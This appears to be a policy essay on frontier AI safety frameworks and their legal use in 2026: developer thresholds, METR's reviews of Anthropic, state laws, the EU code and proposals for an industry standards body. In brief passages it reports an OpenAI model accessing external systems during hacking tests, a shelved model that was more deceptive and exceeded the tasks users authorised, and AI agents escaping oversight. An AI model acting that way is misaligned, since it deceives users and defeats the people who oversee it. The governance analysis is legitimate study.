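Events in the second half of 2026 gave better evidence than scores can, because OpenAI had to make expensive decisions and Anthropic had to decide whether it had reached one of its own thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. OpenAI tightened its controls on research systems, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and reward), and said it was rewriting its safety framework.

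In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

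These decisions show that a frontier developer will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. It is less certain that OpenAI acted because of its published framework. The main thresholds in the 2025 version concern what a model can do, such as help with a weapon, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it behaved. OpenAI may have applied an unpublished internal standard. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers will not want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

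The August pause is stronger evidence of restraint, because pausing a training run doesn't disappoint customers. But OpenAI admitted when it decided to pause that its framework needed rewriting, so the executives' judgement seems to have mattered more than the text. The framework may still have helped indirectly, because a company that has promised to test for dangerous hacking ability needs staff to run the tests, and those staff can then raise the alarm.

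### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was tested in November. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. The second condition also requires that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and that continuing the trend seems likely to speed up progress further.

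In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a normal year triples both computing power and training efficiency, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, read the private version. Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

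METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, or about 23.6 months of normal progress in a year. The threshold is 24 months. Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

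The disagreement was therefore about how to describe a close call, and it is not evidence that Anthropic hid a clear breach. Still, the company had good reason to prefer the lower assessment, and it had narrowed the threshold a week before the date the report covered. Its reason for the change was sensible, because if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, progress may stay steady rather than accelerate out of control. But a company that can redefine a limit while approaching it will find it hard to prove that it didn't do so to avoid crossing it.

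Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the prospectus's first version, on 26 October, warned only that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, Anthropic admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

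Anthropic used its discretion cautiously when it declared the threshold met before its observations required it to. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the filing does not identify the future models or include the company's estimate of how much faster progress will become.

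Anthropic reached the threshold in November, but this did not oblige it to stop. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish reports for outside review. These measures would be useful, but under the 2025 policy, a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI research would have called for specified safeguards. Anthropic had also promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It removed that firmer promise in February, before reaching the threshold.

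It is also unclear whether the clauses about rivals now apply. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models it concludes have crossed this threshold. In its 9 November technical report on its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think the model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. So Anthropic can meet the threshold as a company without having a "highly capable" model. The clause on being in the lead also covers a model that the company will "imminently" develop, but only Anthropic knows how soon that might be.

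### What the outside reviewer may publish

METR's access was much better than the public's, and without it nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close the August estimate was. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing.

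The terms for a smaller review in October had been formally stricter. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

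Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could make the danger worse. INPO's reports on nuclear plants are confidential too, but a federal regulator can close those plants. Anthropic can carry on even if METR tells the public that Anthropic's description is too mild.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Someone other than the developers can write a framework. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions of international affairs, then developed a set of principles in confidential talks with participants. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published on 4 December, lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic,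 Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people had taken part, alongside people from government, universities and charities.

The ten principles listed in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) call for AI that benefits people and the environment, human accountability in the most consequential decisions, and caution, which they describe as common sense, with the most advanced systems. They also call for developers to build in safety, honesty and transparency from the start. The foundation says it aims to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

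It is unclear whether the companies have formally signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC as calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The foundation mentions only participants and contributors, and Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. OpenAI's George Osborne publicly welcomed them. Welcoming the principles commits a company to less than signing them would, but the difference is small because the principles are so general.

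Unlike the safety frameworks, the principles have an outside drafter, but it is hard to see how a company could break them. Anthropic's policy defines "double the rate of progress", so METR could compare the company's figures with the definition and object to a description that was off by a few hundredths. Nobody could check a principle that caution is common sense in this way, because a company that releases a risky model can say that it was cautious. AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis praising the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values. That may be a good use for such a text, and agreement on values could make rules easier to negotiate later. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers still have to establish who is accountable at each stage of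 a system's life, monitor the system as it changes, and be able to intervene when it goes wrong.

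## How AI laws build on what developers write

Since 2026, California has been able to sue a developer that ignores its own safety framework. Before then, the developer risked little more than embarrassment. A similar duty to follow the framework takes effect in New York in January 2027 and in Illinois a year later. Since 2025, developers in the European Union have had to show how they control severe risks. These laws add different amounts to what the company has written, depending on who writes the standard, who can reject it, who checks compliance and what the penalties are for a breach.

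### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics listed in the law, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release.

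The first item on the list is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". An industry text could gain legal weight through this clause. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum publishes a method for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and most developers adopt it. A developer that prefers another method would then have to publish an account of how it incorporates best practices without citing the best-known example. This would be legal, because the act requires a description and does not name any standard. Following the Forum's method would not earn the developer anything like the EU's presumption of conformity either. But a judge or a journalist could compare the developer's approach with the Forum's method.

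California's legislature knew that SB 53 prescribed little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers just before the final votes, calls the bill "a very light-touch approach". It explains that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could lawfully answer that it does very little.

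Since no official approves the framework in advance, the state can reject it only in court. The Attorney General can sue if the framework omits a required topic, but has no clear ground to sue if it covers one badly. A developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework, so the public may be reading an outdated version for up to a month.

The state learns about compliance mostly from the developer. With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report serious incidents within 15 days. It may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material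 it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for the framework duty.

### Two developers in court

Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch, with equally dangerous models. Their frameworks cover the same ten topics, but Alder's contains 40 promises that an outsider could check, while Birch's contains only four. For example, Alder promises to have outside biologists test every new model, and to delay a release if its filters miss more than 1% of dangerous requests. On outside testing, Birch says it will consider using external experts where appropriate.

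If each promise has a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, the Attorney General discovers one breach in four, and the court always imposes the maximum penalty, Alder can expect two breaches and $500,000 in penalties a year. Birch can expect 0.2 breaches and $50,000. Alder's expected penalties are ten times as high because it made more promises, even if it is also more careful in practice.

The act is also harsher on broken promises than on misleading statements. A developer that misdescribes its risks has a defence if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable. It has no such defence if it fails to follow its own framework, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. Alder would therefore break its framework if it released a model after an honest mix-up over a test, whereas Birch could skip the test without breaking its own, provided that somebody had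 considered it.

The difference is only $450,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. But the company's lawyers also have to consider the publicity of a lawsuit and the internal documents it might expose. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their legal duties in separate documents from their voluntary policies. They may do this only because it makes several laws easier to handle at once, but a cautious lawyer would also recommend it to Alder.

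Birch's advantage could disappear if its model hurt somebody. SB 53 leaves all other legal remedies in place, so the victims could still sue for negligence. They could use Alder's framework to show that a developer of the same size had thought outside testing both necessary and affordable, as the barge owners did with the one coastal line that supplied its tugs with radios. If Alder broke its promise and faced such a suit, its own framework would show that it knew the testing was needed. Negligence law therefore gives Birch some reason to promise more, or at least to do more. But victims can sue only after they are harmed, and they would have to prove that the missing test would have prevented the harm.

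### The case for disclosure

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, supporters see the law as a critical first step towards transparency, and Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. Their case holds even if the first frameworks are weak, because once every large developer has to address the same ten topics, researchers can compare the answers, and a company with a poor answer has to defend it to customers, staff and reporters.

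The law also limits how far developers can backslide, though the minimum it sets is low. Before it took effect, a developer could have withdrawn its framework without saying anything. Now it has to keep one, review it every year and explain each material change. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, outsiders could argue about its reasons because the company had published them. Anthropic would probably have published them without the law, so the duty matters more for less open developers.

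Employees may be the best source of information for enforcing the act. If Alder's executives overruled the biologists, for example, somebody on the safety team would know. The act bars a developer from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for telling the Attorney General that it has broken the law. The developer must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally show the complaints to its directors every quarter.

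In late 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argued against copying SB 53 nationally. It called the law a good first step for transparency but objected that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". The state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and would probably catch only fairly egregious cases.

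The group's second, more fundamental objection is that even if the state could verify every commitment, nothing in the act requires the commitments to be adequate. A company could say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A developer that discovered a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have no duty under the act to reduce it. The group also pointed out that the act gives nobody emergency powers and lets no agency update its requirements. The Department of Technology will recommend changes to the key definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

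This reading of the text is right. A large company would be embarrassed to publish a framework as empty as the group's example, and none of the leading developers has done so. But without going that far, a developer can do what Birch did and fill its framework with statements that are true, relevant and impossible to break.

The two objections are also connected, because better enforcement gives developers a stronger reason to promise less unless a law also specifies what a framework must promise. Suppose California had hired enough inspectors to discover three out of four breaches. Alder's expected penalties would rise to $1.5 million and Birch's to $150,000, so the extra penalty Alder could expect for promising more would triple to $1.35 million. Raising the maximum penalty has the same effect.

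### What the bill lost on the way

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill than SB 53. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits, and created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models, took no account of where people used them, and was not based on enough evidence. A group of academics and policy experts then wrote a report for him, which became the basis of SB 53.

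The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the amendments made to the new bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covers. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internally used models confidential.

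The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended. This is good evidence that the opposition influenced the law. But Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires a shift away from the public interest, and people disagree about what the public interest was in this case. The governor had already rejected one bill, so legislators may have accepted weaker terms to get any law at all. Industry was also divided, with Anthropic supporting the bill alongside labour unions and AI safety groups. Anthropic already published a framework, so it had less to lose from the bill than a rival that did not.

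### New York adds an office

New York's RAISE Act did set a standard at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation described it at the time as requiring developers to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards, and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, she signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026.

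The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. The Act now lists the same ten topics in nearly the same words and no longer prohibits releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

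New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. A New York developer has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" the topic. The wording could matter to Birch, because saying that it considers testing where appropriate gives little detail about how it handles testing. New York developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours.

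The larger difference is that New York's act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers it oversees. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement promoting the act, presents this office as one of the act's main advantages over California's law. The office will receive incident reports, publish an annual report on AI safety and issue regulations to implement the act. It may also consider requiring more reporting or publication, and could ask developers to send it their frameworks.

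These powers concern information. The office could reasonably use them to define "in detail", and a strict definition would make vague frameworks risky. The office would find it much harder to order a developer to adopt a particular safeguard, since the act doesn't require any specific one. The developer still writes the standard, but the state will at least employ people to read it, and California has no equivalent staff. Those people could become good judges of frameworks, or they could learn what a framework should look like from the few companies that write them, as drug inspectors learned about validation from GAMP.

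### Illinois sends in an auditor

Illinois took up the idea that California had dropped. Its legislature passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers.

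The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again uses California's framework topics, and its penalties match New York's. It also adds a new requirement. From 1 January 2028, when the framework duty also begins, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

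The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules exclude the worst arrangements, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to go easy on the developer. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer other services could do the audit. Auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest and how they manage them. Under Anthropic's policy, by comparison, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the outside reviewer of a risk report, so executives cannot choose the reviewer alone.

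The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Such restrictions make sense because an auditor's laptop would be an attractive target for anyone trying to steal the details of a model. But an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it difficult to defend a critical finding when the company disputes it.

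The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, describing any material deviations and recommending improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If they ask for the full report, the act lets the developer withhold the same kinds of information from them as from the public. The Attorney General might obtain more through a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect that the missing passages justified one.

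### What the auditor measures against

An auditor under SB 315 has to use the act, which mostly lists topics, and the framework the developer wrote, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules the company did not write.

If Alder's filters missed 1.8% of dangerous requests and it released the model anyway, the auditor can compare that figure with the promised 1% and report a deviation. At Birch, the auditor asks whether anyone considered outside testing and finds a record of two executives discussing it for ten minutes, which means Birch has complied. A reader who saw only the published summaries would conclude that Birch was the more reliable company.

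The chemical industry's outside auditors also checked systems instead of results, and their audits had no significant effect on emissions or accidents. The Illinois audit is somewhat better designed because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has designated senior people to implement the framework and given them the authority to do it. That last requirement addresses Edelman's problem of the compliance officer with no authority. A serious auditor would ask when the responsible executive last stopped something and what happened next.

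The act also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial accounts but have hardly begun to develop for the safety of frontier models. Somebody will have to write them before 2028, and the most likely authors are the developers, the few organisations that already test their models, and the accounting and consulting firms that hope to sell the audits. The state has therefore left a second gap for private authors to fill. Demanding standards could do a lot of good by requiring auditors to comment on promises that are too vague to test, while weak standards could reduce the audit to a check that the documents exist.

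Levi and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, to find and fix problems early. This is sensible advice, and it may improve safety if a developer fixes the problems the auditor finds in its testing. However, the developer could instead rewrite its promise to match the testing it already does.

An auditor can be useful even without an outside standard to audit against. With no auditor, the public has only the company's word that it kept its promises, including the strict ones. METR's reviews of Anthropic have shown how much a capable outsider can add, even where the company defined the threshold. But those reviews worked because Anthropic had committed to a number. The audit will help the public most at companies that have written definite commitments, which SB 315 does not require.

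### Three states, one text

A developer cannot easily offer a model to the whole country while leaving out three large states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore calls the three states' acts substantially harmonised and "a de facto national compliance standard". Skadden's lawyers call them part of an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are defensible because the acts' framework topics are almost identical, but their incident-reporting deadlines, filing requirements and audits differ.

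The text that the two laws share came from industry. New York's legislators repeated California's finding that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice". Both states took a form of document that companies had invented, made it compulsory, and left the companies to fill it in. The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about this kind of agenda-setting. The legislators' choice may still have been reasonable, because in 2025 nobody outside the companies had a tested alternative, and a law that specified particular tests might have been obsolete within a year.

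The states have also prepared for a federal text to replace parts of their own laws. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document satisfies the state's reporting duty, but breaks state law if it fails to meet the document's standards. Guidance ordinarily isn't binding, so this would be an unusual way for it to become enforceable. If the federal guidance relied on an industry's method, as the FDA's did when it referred firms to GAMP, a private text could become part of a state duty without any legislature voting on it.

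Illinois's version covers the whole act and is more demanding, because a federal document qualifies only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### Europe: a code that developers did not write

The EU's AI Act gives developers less control over the standard than California's SB 53, which mainly requires a developer to describe its approach and then follow it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

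The act states the duties briefly and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting. Nearly a thousand participants, including companies, researchers and civil society groups, could comment on successive drafts before the Commission published the code in July 2025. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaigners complained that this gave them privileged access. The developers influenced the text, but the experts decided what went into it.

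The code's chapter on safety and security still asks each developer to write its own framework and decide how much risk it will accept, as the American laws do, and it plainly borrows from the companies' voluntary policies. But it specifies much more closely what the framework must contain, so Birch could not satisfy it with a promise to consider testing. Every signatory has to assess the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must also give the AI Office its framework, and a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market.

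Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that follows it can use it to show compliance with the act, while one that doesn't has to prove to the Commission that its own methods are adequate. This makes the code de facto regulation for most firms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company can handle the extra work of justifying its own methods, or at least thinks it can.

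The Commission can review a developer's approach and reject it. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, requiring safeguards and, in serious cases, restricting or recalling the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. These powers are recent, so it is too early to know whether the Commission has enough specialists to challenge a leading developer's risk assessment, or is willing to do so.

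The code is meant to be used until harmonised standards exist. Those standards would give developers stronger protection, in the form of a presumption of conformity. A private joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, has been working mainly on standards for the act's separate rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for those standards. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because companies did not yet have the standards they were supposed to use.

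Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined that committee's membership in January 2025 and found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. This does not prove that these members slowed or weakened the work. European standards usually take longer than two years, so the deadline was always optimistic, and many of the people who understand the subject work for companies. The committee's drafts might settle the question, but the public cannot easily obtain them. The code's drafters published their drafts and finished in under a year.

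The table compares the four arrangements.

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who may reject it | Who checks compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | A court, if a topic is missing | The Attorney General, relying on reports and tips | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | A court, if a topic is missing or lacks detail | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
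| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | A court, if a topic is missing | An auditor whom the developer hires, then the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU, AI Act | The developer, normally within a code by independent experts | The European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What Congress has considered

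The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its first cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would set uniform national standards for these requirements to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

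In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed a different emphasis in an outline of six principles, which is not yet a bill. According to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026), the outline calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. A mandatory safety standard could require Birch to take particular measures, not just to publish the ones it has chosen.

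One dispute is over whether a federal law should replace the states' laws. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, two days after Cantwell's announcement, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that it must. Londono says experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. This argument will become stronger if more states pass laws that differ. For now, a developer can use largely the same framework in all three states, so the patchwork mostly adds the cost of extra filings and the Illinois audit.

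The content of the federal law matters more than its uniformity. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode the states, developers would have one rule to follow, but the public would lose the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a state legislature that passes hundreds of bills a year can correct a weak AI law fairly quickly, while Congress may need years even when its members agree. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change what frameworks must cover, and to let agencies set and enforce formal standards.

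On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate with 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to set minimum federal standards that states may exceed. They cited a series of incidents during the summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight, and accounts from several whistleblowers.

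Some of the signatories had backed the laws they now consider insufficient. The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and Alex Bores, who signed as an individual, sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. This suggests that at least some supporters of the transparency laws saw them as a first step, which counts against treating those laws as a settlement that both sides accepted.

The letter's signatories are less convincing when they claim that experience has proved, "time and again", that technology companies cannot set their own safety rules. Older industries have a more mixed record. The nuclear operators' institute set demanding standards for its members, though it was backed by a federal regulator that could close a plant. The signatories also don't say where the government would find people able to write the standards. An agency without such people might well turn to the industry,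 and federal policy would encourage it to, because agencies must normally use private consensus standards instead of writing their own. The offshore drilling regulator turned to its industry after the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster, when it made the American Petroleum Institute's text compulsory. AI companies could therefore still end up writing the mandatory, binding and enforceable standards that the signatories demand.

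Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it. Until that happens, the strongest duty American law places on developers regarding their frameworks is to follow them.

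## The plan for an industry-run standards body for frontier AI

The state AI laws include no common standard for judging developers' safety frameworks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write one, and they plan to do it through a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA can put a firm out of business, but federal law gives it that power and a federal agency supervises how it is used. The AI companies' latest plan doesn't include supervision by a federal agency.

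### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations to police their own trade, provided the associations registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The main association was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

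Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees pay for most of its work. Its staff write rules, examine firms' records and investigate complaints. They can fine or expel a firm and bar individual brokers. An expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public. Public governors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

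FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject them and can also amend them on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If FINRA neglects its duties, the SEC can censure it or remove its directors. This arrangement is enforced self-regulation, except that an association writes one set of rules for all its members.

One of NASD's most useful rules cost its own members money. Until 2002, investors buying a corporate bond usually could not find out what others had just paid for it, so they could not tell whether the dealer was overcharging. NASD then made dealers report their trades and began publishing the prices. Economists comparing trades before and after the change found that institutional investors' trading costs fell by about half on the bonds it covered. Costs also fell by about a fifth on other bonds, so the rule may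 not explain the whole improvement. The SEC had pressed for the change, and the brokers might not have made it otherwise.

NASD had failed badly a few years earlier. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers in many leading stocks on Nasdaq, a market that NASD owned, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. NASD was the dealers' own regulator, and it had not stopped a practice that enriched its members. In 1996 the SEC, its federal supervisor, censured NASD and got it to agree to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

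Critics think FINRA is still too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. For example, a firm that saves $10 million a year by neglecting its checks and pays a $5 million fine every second year comes out ahead by an average of $7.5 million a year. Kahn also reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it applied the label to none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigators, who have an interest in such findings, but it worked from public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

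### Two proposals from the developers

In the summer of 2026 the American government began to improvise controls on AI models. A presidential order in June set up a 30-day review of the models most capable of hacking, but according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the review was voluntary and the government could not use it to block a launch. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that officials then used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

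Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would follow FINRA's model, and the federal government would oversee it. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority.

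The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would share such a model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. They would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was at stake. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers could not train a model to pass them.

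Developers would take part voluntarily until the tests had proved effective. After that, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

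Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests had proved effective, or by what date. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research nonprofit, told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. A date matters because a voluntary phase can last a long time, as it did in offshore drilling, where it lasted almost two decades.

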